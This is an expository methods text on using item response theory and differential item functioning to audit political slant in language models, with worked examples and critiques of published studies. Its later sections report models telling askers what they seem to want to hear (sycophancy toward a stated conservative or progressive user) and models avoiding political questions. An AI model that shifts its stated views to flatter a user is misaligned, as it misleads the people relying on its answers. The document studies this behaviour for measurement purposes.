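Item response theory is a family of models that explain each answer by a hidden trait of the respondent and the properties of the item. In an exam the trait is ability. In a political test it is a position from left to right, written $\theta$, which the analyst has to infer from the answers. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that respondent $m$ chooses the right-wing answer to item $i$:

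$$P(Y_{mi} = 1) = \frac{\exp(a_i(\theta_m - b_i))}{1 + \exp(a_i(\theta_m - b_i))}$$

The letters $a$ and $b$ are standard in this field and are unrelated to the item and prompt deviations of earlier sections. The item's location, $b_i$, is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to give either answer. Its discrimination, $a_i$, describes how sharply the item separates respondents on either side of that position. A respondent one unit to the right of the location gives the right-wing answer 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2.

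Two statements used in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) show what location means. One is that abortion should be legal within the first 12 weeks, and the other is that it should be legal if the pregnancy seriously threatens the mother's health. Disagreeing is the conservative answer to both, but many people who reject the first accept the second. If the locations are 1 and 3 and both discriminations are 1.5, a respondent at $\theta = 1$ rejects the first statement half the time and the second 5% of the time.

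If every model answers every item, the locations don't change the ranking, because the estimate of $\theta$ depends only on the sum of the answers weighted by discrimination. The locations matter when models refuse different questions, because they make it possible to compare the score of a model that answers only mild statements with that of a model that answers only extreme ones.

Political scientists use the same model for votes in parliaments, with bills as items. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) describes the usual reasoning. A legislator at position $\theta$ compares the policy that results if the bill passes, $\zeta$, with the policy if it fails, $\psi$, and dislikes each in proportion to its squared distance. The advantage of voting yes is

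$$-(\theta - \zeta)^2 + (\theta - \psi)^2 = 2(\zeta - \psi)\left(\theta - \frac{\zeta + \psi}{2}\right)$$

plus some random noise. This has the same form as $a(\theta - b)$. The location of a bill is halfway between the two policies, and its discrimination grows with the distance between them.

Many questionnaires offer ordered answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The generalized partial credit model handles these by applying the same curve to each pair of neighbouring answers:

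$$P(Y = k \mid Y = k-1 \text{ or } k) = \frac{\exp(a(\theta - b_k))}{1 + \exp(a(\theta - b_k))}$$

An item with four answers has three thresholds. If the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1 and the discrimination is 1, a respondent at $\theta = 0$ chooses the four answers with probabilities of 13%, 37%, 37% and 13%. At $\theta = 1$ the probabilities are 2%, 15%, 41% and 41%. The thresholds can differ between items, so the model doesn't assume that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is the same size for every item.

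### When an item works differently for two groups

Differential item functioning, or DIF, occurs when two groups at the same level of the trait have different probabilities of giving a particular answer. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, write it as a change in the item's parameters. With $G = 0$ for one group and $G = 1$ for the other, the log odds of the right-wing answer are

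$$(a + a_{DIF}\,G)(\theta - b - b_{DIF}\,G)$$

DIF is uniform if only the item's location differs between groups. Suppose an item's discrimination is 1 for both model families, but its location is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. At $\theta = 0$, A's models give the right-wing answer 50% of the time and B's 27%. At $\theta = 2$, the figures are 88% and 73%. A's models are more likely than B's to give the right-wing answer at every position.

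DIF is non-uniform if the discrimination differs between model families. If the location is 0 for both families but the discrimination is 1 for A and 2 for B, A gives more right-wing answers than B on the left of the scale (27% against 12% at $\theta = -1$) and fewer on the right (73% against 88% at $\theta = 1$).

Two model families can differ in their raw answers to an item that has no differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose that, in both families, left-leaning models agree with a right-wing statement 30% of the time and right-leaning models 70% of the time. If family A has 20 left-leaning and 80 right-leaning models, and family B has the reverse, then A's models agree 62% of the time and B's 38%. This gap correctly reflects that A's models are, on average, further right.

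DIF doesn't always justify removing an item. Cichrová and colleagues note that it points to a second trait, and that keeping the item can be reasonable if that trait is part of what the test is meant to measure. A model family that is further left on abortion than on everything else will show DIF on abortion items, and deleting those items would hide a real position. Deleting an item makes more sense if the DIF comes from a word that one developer's filter blocks.

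### The Mantel-Haenszel test on one item

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a traditional way to detect uniform DIF. The analyst sorts respondents into strata with similar total scores, then compares the two groups within each stratum. Take an invented example with 100 models from each family and a right-wing statement:

| Overall lean | A agrees | A disagrees | B agrees | B disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
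| Further left | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Further right | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Within each stratum of 100 models, the analyst multiplies the number of A's models that agree by the number of B's that disagree, and divides by the number of models. The sum over strata goes on top of the fraction. The opposite products, A disagrees times B agrees, go underneath:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\frac{30 \times 30}{100} + \frac{40 \times 20}{100}}{\frac{20 \times 20}{100} + \frac{10 \times 30}{100}} = \frac{9 + 8}{4 + 3} = \frac{17}{7} \approx 2.4$$

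The common odds ratio is about 2.4, meaning that at the same overall lean, the odds of agreeing are about 2.4 times as high for A's models as for B's. An item without differential item functioning (DIF) would have a ratio of 1.

The Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, converts the ratio to what it calls the delta scale:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln(2.43) \approx -2.1$$

Absolute deltas below 1 count as negligible, and those of 1.5 or more count as large. If half of A's models would agree, about 35% of B's would at a delta of −1.5 and about 29% at −2.1.

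To test whether chance could explain the result, the analyst compares the number of A's models that agree with the number expected without DIF. The left stratum has 50 agreements in all and half its models are A's, so the expected number is 25. In the right stratum it is 35. A's models agree 70 times, 10 more than expected. The test subtracts 0.5 from that difference, squares it and divides by the variance, which is 11.6 here:

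$$\frac{(10 - 0.5)^2}{11.6} \approx 7.8$$

Without DIF, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so this item has statistically significant DIF. The size of the DIF is much less certain, since the 95% interval for delta runs from about −3.5 to −0.7, which includes both negligible and very large effects.

Developers have far fewer than 100 independent models per family. With ten models per family and the same proportions, the odds ratio is still 17/7, but the test statistic falls to 0.2. An auditor comparing two developers would usually miss DIF of this size.

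The test can also miss non-uniform DIF, since differences in opposite directions cancel. If A's models agreed 30 times and B's 40 times in the right stratum, with the left stratum unchanged, the numerator would be 9 + 3 and the denominator 4 + 8. The odds ratio would then be 1, even though the families differ by 20 percentage points in both strata. Logistic regression avoids this by including a term for the group and another for the group multiplied by the trait. A non-zero coefficient on the second term indicates non-uniform DIF.

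Wide strata cause a different error. If A's models are further right than B's within the "further left" stratum, the test will count some of that real difference as DIF.

### Why DIF is relative

DIF analysis needs a reference point for each group, and it has to come from the items themselves. Suppose every item's location is $c$ higher for family B. Then

$$\theta_B - (b_i + c) = (\theta_B - c) - b_i$$

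The answers are the same as if the items worked identically and B's models were $c$ further left. No item has detectable DIF, because the trait estimate absorbs the whole shift. Polls have the same problem when every firm errs by the same amount.

Analysts therefore choose anchor items, which they assume work the same way for both groups, and measure the other items against them. The choice can reverse the result. In this invented test, four of the five items have locations 0.5 too high for family B, and only item 5 is sound:

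| | True shift | If shifts average zero | Item 1 as anchor | Item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 4 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Item 5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Error in B's position | | 0.4 too far left | 0.5 too far left | none |

An analyst who assumes that the shifts average zero will flag item 5, the only item that works properly. Purification, a common refinement, removes flagged items from the matching score and repeats the analysis, which would make things worse here. It works when most items are sound, and the analyst has to judge whether they are using evidence from outside the data, such as an expert review of the wording.

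Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis works well for finding individual items that behave differently from the rest of a test, but it can't detect a bias that all the items share. It can catch some format effects, because a model family that tends to agree with any statement will show DIF in opposite directions on left-wing and right-wing statements.

### What DIF tests have found in language models

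The closest precedent for comparing AI developers concerns safety rather than politics. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful behaviour, using published results for 81 models. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, matched in three bands of overall tendency to refuse. To guard against false alarms when testing 398 items at once, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and used the largest statistic from each to set a cut-off.

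A handful of items were still flagged as differing between the developers, but most of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched models on narrower scores, such as refusals of copyright requests alone. A single refusal trait also predicted held-out answers poorly. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.470 with one trait in the two-parameter model and 0.258 with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and copyright.

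The same thing could easily happen in a political audit. If family A were left-wing on economics and right-wing on crime, family B were the opposite, and both averaged zero, matching on the overall average would flag almost every item. Matching on economic lean for the economic items and on crime lean for the crime items would flag none. Some real models have offsetting positions, such as Mistral Large in the tests by Aldahoul and colleagues, so a single left-right score is a poor basis for matching.

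Stewart and colleagues caution that the remaining pattern could still reflect real differences between developers in particular areas. They add that nobody has established whether such small groups of related models are adequate for these tests.

Effects were much larger when the groups were languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models two translated ability tests, MGSM (maths word problems) and Global MMLU (subjects from business to medicine). For each language, they took the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors, then tested whether the other items were harder or easier than in English.

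| Test | Items with significant DIF | Range across languages | Average shift (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 |

A shift of 1.14 in log odds is about 2.7 on the delta scale, well above the threshold for large DIF. Pooled over both tests, the average shift changed the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

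The percentages may be somewhat too high, because many open models are modified versions of the same few originals and the standard errors probably treat them as independent. Still, an average shift of 22 points is too large to dismiss. Discrimination was also much less stable across languages than difficulty, so an auditor who weights political statements by how well they separate models in English should not assume the weights hold in another language.

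These tests have right answers, which political statements don't. If anything, political items are likely to be less consistent across languages. Difficulty varied more across languages for the humanities and social sciences than for science and medicine, and a word like "liberal" has different political meanings in different countries.

### Modelling refusals before direction

Wachter and colleagues made one of the few attempts to build an item response model for political slant in language models. They started from a psychological scale of American social and economic conservatism, wrote statements in 17 subject areas, and had eight experts and peers review them. The final test has 105 statements.

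To get models with known leanings for calibration, they fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B on a few dozen example answers, producing a liberal and a conservative version of each. With the two originals, this made six models. Each answered every statement 105 times in free text, and another model, Mistral Small, sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

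The analysis has two stages. A two-parameter logistic model first estimates each model's tendency to avoid answering, along with how likely each statement is to provoke avoidance. A generalized partial credit model then estimates direction from the remaining answers. The average avoidance rates were very different:

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
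| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

On the direction scale, both original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. The statements that best separated left from right were that everyone should have access to state-funded healthcare and that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid taking sides and are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

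Separating avoidance from direction improves an audit. Suppose a model answers 8% of statements, and its answers have an average score of −0.60. An auditor who treats refusals as missing reports a strong left lean of −0.60, while one who counts them as neutral reports about −0.05. An auditor who uses the two-stage approach reports both that the model seldom takes a side and that it leans left when it does.

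But high avoidance isn't evidence of a balanced model. If a model is given 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing statements of similar strength, agrees with 20 of the left-wing ones, and declines to take a side on the other 80, its avoidance is itself slanted, because it avoids 60% of the left-wing statements and all of the right-wing ones. The auditor can check for this by comparing avoidance rates on left-wing and right-wing statements, or by fitting both stages together and allowing the two traits to be correlated.

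The direction score for the original GPT-3.5 is also based only on the 7.45% of answers in which it took a side, which is about eight statements per run. If those statements were mostly uncontroversial, such as the claim that religious freedom is a pillar of a just society, the score is weak evidence of the model's slant on abortion or guns. The item locations help correct for this, but only if the curve estimated from the fine-tuned models also fits the original.

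### How far the calibration can be trusted

Wachter and colleagues collected 630 responses to each statement because a rule of thumb calls for at least five respondents per item, and five times 105 is 525. The rule assumes independent respondents. Here there were six models with 105 runs each, and runs of the same model resemble each other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model, the number of independent respondents that would give the same precision for an average is

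$$n_{eff} = \frac{630}{1 + 104\rho}$$

That is about 12 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 7 for a correlation of 0.9. Contreras (2026) handled the same issue in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by weighting the repeated runs so that each model counted once, which gave an effective sample of 25.

The discrimination estimates have a related weakness. Four of the six models were trained on a small set of examples to be liberal or conservative, so a statement that resembles those examples will appear to discriminate well, even though it may not separate two ordinary chatbots.

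The zero point also depends on the calibration models. For example, if the liberal version is at −2, the original at 0 and the conservative version at +2, the original is at the midpoint. Heavier training that moved the conservative version to +4 would shift the midpoint to +1, and the unchanged original would appear one unit left of centre. This is a practical concern because the liberal Llama had 16 training examples and the conservative one had 33. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is relative to the models they chose, and call the work a pilot study.

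The paper gives the denominator of the logistic curve as $1 - \exp(a(\theta - b))$ in both stages, but it should be $1 + \exp(a(\theta - b))$. With a discrimination of 1, the printed version gives a respondent one unit above the location a probability of −1.58, and it divides by zero at the location itself. The formula for graded answers also conditions on the answer being at or above the lower category, whereas the generalized partial credit model conditions on the answer being in one of two neighbouring categories. Wachter and colleagues fitted their models with mirt, an established software package, so the misprints probably didn't affect the estimates, but anyone who programs the method from the paper will need to correct them.

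They also mention detecting DIF between model families as an advantage of item response theory, but report no DIF test. Such a test would have meant little, because there were two families of three models each and four of the six models were deliberately altered.

### Whether human questionnaires measure the same trait in models

Auditors often place models on the same scale as voters or politicians. That comparison assumes measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same value of the trait have the same distribution of answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate it with a linear model of the answer to item $i$:

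$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the item's intercept, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and $\lambda_i$ is the loading, which corresponds to discrimination. Equal loadings in both groups give a weak form of invariance. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts, or equal thresholds if answers are ordered, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains. If an intercept were higher for models than for people, models would score higher even with the same trait level.

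Sühr and colleagues checked one personality test item about being inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of variance explained, so the trait explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in the model's.

This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between runs of one model. Those runs could vary almost at random even if the test separated different models well. Sühr and colleagues say that treating a model as a population is disputable, and that it isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be.

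Studies that compare many models are more informative. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires designed to measure many separate human traits. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. Models that scored higher on it tended to describe themselves more as having conscious experience and to give fewer socially desirable answers. Models therefore seem to differ from each other in different ways than people do.

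Models answering as real people reproduce human patterns only partly. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and the same workplace questionnaires. The models usually got the direction of relationships right. But on a measure of work engagement, the match between human and model factor structures was no better than chance for 10 of the 37. The models also used less of the answer scale, with a standard deviation of 0.79 within each questionnaire, against 1.19 for people. Audits that tell a model to answer as a voter may have the same problems, although workplace attitudes are not political ones.

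*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance often fails between human populations too, so its failure in models is a poor reason to call them unrealistic. That is a fair point about realism, but failed invariance still undermines an auditor's comparison of average scores, just as it would undermine a comparison between two countries.

Contreras designed a 300-item questionnaire for language models about habits such as over-refusal and unsolicited disclaimers, and found five highly reliable factors. Yet the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of how the same models behaved (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). A political questionnaire could likewise have excellent item statistics and still fail to predict the slant of the essays and summaries people ask for.

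An auditor can still report that a model gives the same answers as the median voter. But claiming that the model is as left-wing as some group of voters, or that it will answer other questions as they would, requires invariance, and the evidence for invariance is weak.

### How little is known about political items

No published study seems to apply a conventional DIF test to political items across families of language models. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that researchers mainly discuss DIF where language models are used to test people. The closest studies compare languages, and they omit matching on the trait, the step that defines DIF.

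*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers item by item, including whether a model answers at all, but distinguishes this from conventional differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes the same kind of comparison for the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. Neither paper fits a full model of the hidden trait.

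Its results show why a proper test would be worthwhile. Four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models changed order between English and either of the other languages, though some of the models were nearly tied. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 moved from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2 moved the other way, from −5.7 to −7.4, so no single correction for French could fix both.

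Between English and Spanish, the five most affected of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57% of the total movement, compared with the 28% expected if all 18 had moved equally. Poor translation does not seem to explain most of this movement. Before looking at any answers, the researchers had marked ten of the 62 statements as differing in meaning, and these accounted for only 17% of the economic movement. Most of the large shifts also remained when the statements were machine-translated again.

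The shortage of independent models will limit any test for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers. One way around this is to give the same models two versions of a test, as Dhar and colleagues did, so that each model is compared with itself. The versions could differ in language, answer format or the apparent politics of the user. But a model may really take different positions in different languages, and the auditor can distinguish that from a faulty questionnaire only by including anchor statements known to work equally well in both languages.

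The other option is to estimate the item curves from people's answers. A survey such as the Cooperative Election Study has enough respondents to estimate each item's location and discrimination quite precisely. The auditor can then find the position that best fits a model's answers and look for items where it departs from voters at that position. Language models complicate this because they repeat the same answers across runs. If 60% of matching voters support a policy and a model supports it in every run, the model has picked the more common answer, as a single voter might. The comparison is informative only when many models near that position depart from the voters in the same direction, though models trained on much of the same text may do so together.

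## Consistent shifts from answer format and the presumed asker

Tests for biased questions compare each question with the rest of the questionnaire, so they miss anything that shifts every answer. In political audits, such shifts come mainly from the answer format and from what the prompt implies about the person asking. They repeat on every run, so they look like slant.

### Agreement bias

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. If a questionnaire contains only right-wing statements, a model that agrees with everything will look right-wing.

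The usual remedy is to include statements worded in the opposite direction. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a formula for separating the bias from the trait. Applied to politics, the answer of model $i$ to statement $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, $\theta_i$ is the model's position from left to right, $c_i$ is its agreement bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 if agreeing with the statement is right-wing and −1 if it is left-wing. A model's position therefore moves its answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while agreement bias moves them in the same direction. The auditor can estimate both from the average answers:

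$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{x}_{right} - \bar{x}_{left}), \qquad \hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{x}_{right} + \bar{x}_{left}) - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on right-wing statements and 3.4 on left-wing ones, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its position is 3.3, slightly right of centre, and its agreement bias is 0.7. An auditor using only the right-wing statements would place it 1.0 to the right of centre, and one using only the left-wing statements would place it 0.4 to the left.

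Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. People who agree with "I worry about things" usually disagree with "I keep my cool". Across about 21,000 people, the correlation between such opposing statements was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Across the models it was between +0.61 and +0.81, meaning that models that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias explains 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same answer to every personality statement.

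Questionnaires with few or no reversed statements also looked very reliable, because the bias made a model's answers resemble each other. On balanced questionnaires, the consistency between answers fell to about zero. High internal consistency therefore doesn't show that a questionnaire is reliable when all its statements point the same way.

A political audit of leading chatbots would probably give less extreme results. Most of the 56 models were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models were less biased. The percentages also describe differences between models, so if developers train their chatbots towards similar personalities, even a modest bias can account for most of the remaining differences.

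The bias can also run towards disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in several ways: as a neutral choice between two options (such as "valid" or "void"), as "do you agree that" the first option is right, and as "do you disagree that" it is. Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whatever it means in context. The published counts fit better with a tendency to reject the claim, which in the "disagree" version means answering "yes". GPT-4o picked the first option 63% of the time in the neutral version, but endorsed the same claim 42% of the time when asked if it agreed and 43% when asked if it disagreed. Endorsement also fell in both versions for the other four models. Part of the fall could be a preference for the first option in the neutral version, where the endorsed answer always came first.

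German and Polish showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". An auditor therefore has to estimate the bias for each model.

Its direction matters for the Political Compass. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, count 36 statements where agreement is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing. If "agree" scores 1 and "strongly agree" scores 2, a model that answers "agree" throughout will land $(36 - 20)/62 \approx 0.26$ to the right of centre. They argue that this makes the left-wing scores they found more convincing. But a model that answers "disagree" throughout will land 0.26 to the left. Their most moderate model scored −0.42, so a habit of disagreeing could explain more than half of its lean,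 though only a fifth of the −1.23 at the other extreme. (The scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues recovered puts a model that rejects everything on the authoritarian side. That is hard to square with the statements themselves, which include support for the death penalty.)

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that two models voted "no" on 83% to 94% of real Swiss referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, but a habit of answering "no" would produce the same votes wherever "no" preserves the status quo. Including questions where "yes" preserves the status quo would help distinguish the two explanations.

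### Preference for a position or a letter

Models may also favour an option because of its position in the list or its letter. *GYROval* (2026) notes that if the order of options never changes, this preference adds a constant to each model's score. The constant differs between models, so it doesn't cancel when an auditor compares two of them.

Option A usually comes first, so it is hard to tell a model's preference for the letter from a preference for the position. Reversing the options doesn't help, because the new first option is also labelled A. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that separating the two requires shuffling the letters while the positions stay fixed. An auditor who only wants to cancel the preference can instead balance both positions and letters across the prompts.

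The effect of option order can be very small in current models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five options, and in one set of scenarios Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time and each of the others 18.8% to 20.0% of the time. With 29,580 answers, that difference is too large to be chance. But if the options had always run from left (−1) to right (+1), this preference for the first option would have moved the average score by only 0.02. Smaller models can do worse, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that Phi-3-mini favoured later options for every group of people it simulated.

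### Forced choice

Most political quizzes have no option for "it depends". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass statements and the four possible answers, but did not require them to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the model that did so most often picked one for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 responses that picked no answer, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and 6 refused. Telling the models to choose "or I will lose my job" got answers from GPT-3.5 but hardly any from GPT-4.

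The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text about each statement, such as a blog post, still instructing them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the quiz to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues also report that both models moved to the right on economics. Their percentages correspond to 4 of the 6 changed statements for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. If each change were equally likely to go left or right, results at least this far to the right would occur 34% and 17% of the time. The one-way movement from agreement to disagreement is far stronger evidence of a consistent shift. It suggests agreement bias in the quiz answers, disagreement bias in the written answers, or both.

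Newer models still score differently depending on the answer format. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For the seven models with open weights, multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 71% of cases. Some of the mismatch will come from errors by the AI judges that scored the free text. The models Barmettler tested leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire but agreed most with centrist parties on real referendums. When Contreras measured the same habits with agree-or-disagree statements and with short scenarios, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of 25 models (average correlation −0.07).

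*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forced choice, because the model it studied gave balanced answers when allowed to. This criticism is fair when the claim is about what users normally read. But a forced answer still shows which side a model takes when it has to take one, and some users ask for a one-word verdict.

Free-text answers aren't always balanced either. The Washington Post's test used short answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model was one-sidedly left-wing in 80% of them, while Gemini gave both sides in 93%. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested longer writing tasks before Sweden's 2026 election and found that OpenAI's GPT mostly wrote neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of 107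 issues, while Grok mostly argued for the proposition on 50. The two tests used different model versions and issues, but answer length may partly explain why GPT looks one-sided in the first and balanced in the second.

### Telling the model who is asking

Language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. An audit prompt rarely identifies the asker, but its style may suggest a particular kind of person. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether the presumed asker affects political scores.

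An April 2026 experiment tested six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) on three sets of questions: the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. It then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions with the widest partisan gaps under six conditions, which differed only in an opening sentence about the asker. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

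For the survey questions, they measured how far each model's answer was from the answers of each party's supporters. They used the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match, multiplied by how far those answers would have to move along the answer scale.

When the prompt didn't say who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The researchers then added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican". The table also includes three other askers from a smaller follow-up.

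| Stated asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats (500 questions) | Average distance from Democrats (30 most partisan questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% | 0.26 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% | 0.19 |
| Student doing civics homework | not tested | 0.25 |
| Retiree answering a survey | not tested | 0.29 |
| "Ordinary American" answering a survey | not tested | 0.29 |
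| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% | 0.72 |

Introducing the asker as a conservative reduced the share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Five of the six models also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass. The average shift towards the conservative asker was about eight times as large as the shift towards the progressive one. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing.

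The researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no stated asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. Their descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94% of the time, usually citing the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure how models accommodate a presumed auditor who wants left-wing answers.

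### How much of the default lean this explains

The experiment is good evidence that telling a model who is asking changes its answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the same effect in entirely different models. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all eight models with enough data. The evidence that a presumed liberal auditor causes the default left lean is much weaker.

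A ceiling effect could produce the difference between the two askers. Say 80% of Democrats support a policy. A model that answers "support" is 0.2 away from them, and it can't get any closer because a single answer can't match a divided group. If it switches to "oppose", the distance rises to 0.8, so the model can shift far to the right on this question but no further to the left.

The shares have the same problem. A model might be closer to Democrats on 74% of questions by default, 89% with the progressive asker and 29% with the conservative one, all figures near the middle of the published ranges. It would then have moved 15 of the 26 points available to the left and 45 of the 74 available to the right, or about 60% in each direction. The eightfold ratio is also unstable. When the researchers averaged four repeats, the progressive asker no longer moved the models measurably closer to the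 Democrats, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling effect fits their data, and use it to argue against the idea that models simply resist conservative cues. But a model with its own left lean and ordinary sycophancy would produce the same effect, so the asymmetry doesn't show that the default prompt sounds liberal.

Counting questions as closer to one party or the other also magnifies small shifts. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, switching the model's answer from support to oppose moves it only 0.10 further from the Democrats, but the question now counts as closer to the Republicans. Over the 500 questions, the conservative asker raised the average distance from Democrats by about 0.15, which seems smaller than a drop of 28 to 62 points. The rise was 0.47 on the 30 most partisan questions, so the effect is real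 and large where the parties disagree most.

All six models tested moved further for the conservative asker, and the exact test gives $p = 2/64 \approx 0.031$, the smallest p-value possible with only six models.

To argue that the models were accommodating the asker, the researchers also cite a correlation: models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (0.80). Let $L$ be a model's left lean by default and $L'$ its left lean with the conservative asker. The movement is $L - L'$, so the default lean is in both of the quantities they correlate:

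$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,\, L - L') = \mathrm{Var}(L) - \mathrm{Cov}(L, L')$$

If $L$ and $L'$ were unrelated but had equal variance, the correlation would still be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. With six models, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

Comparing $L$ with $L'$ directly avoids the overlap. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' distance from Democrats with no asker correlates at −0.55 with their distance with the conservative asker. Models that started closer to the Democrats tended to end up further away, as the researchers describe. But the interval runs from −0.94 to 0.47, and without GPT-5 the correlation is only −0.18.

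The conservative opening might also work as an instruction, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Earlier work cited in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* distinguishes "I am" statements about the user from "You are" instructions to the model, but this opening could be either. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted even without such an opening, and that strongly left-leaning models should have resisted an instruction rather than moved furthest. They concede that instruction-following probably contributes, and their argument about resistance depends on the weak correlation. Better evidence comes from another condition, in which the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That opening is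 not ambiguous in this way, and it also moved answers to the right, though by less.

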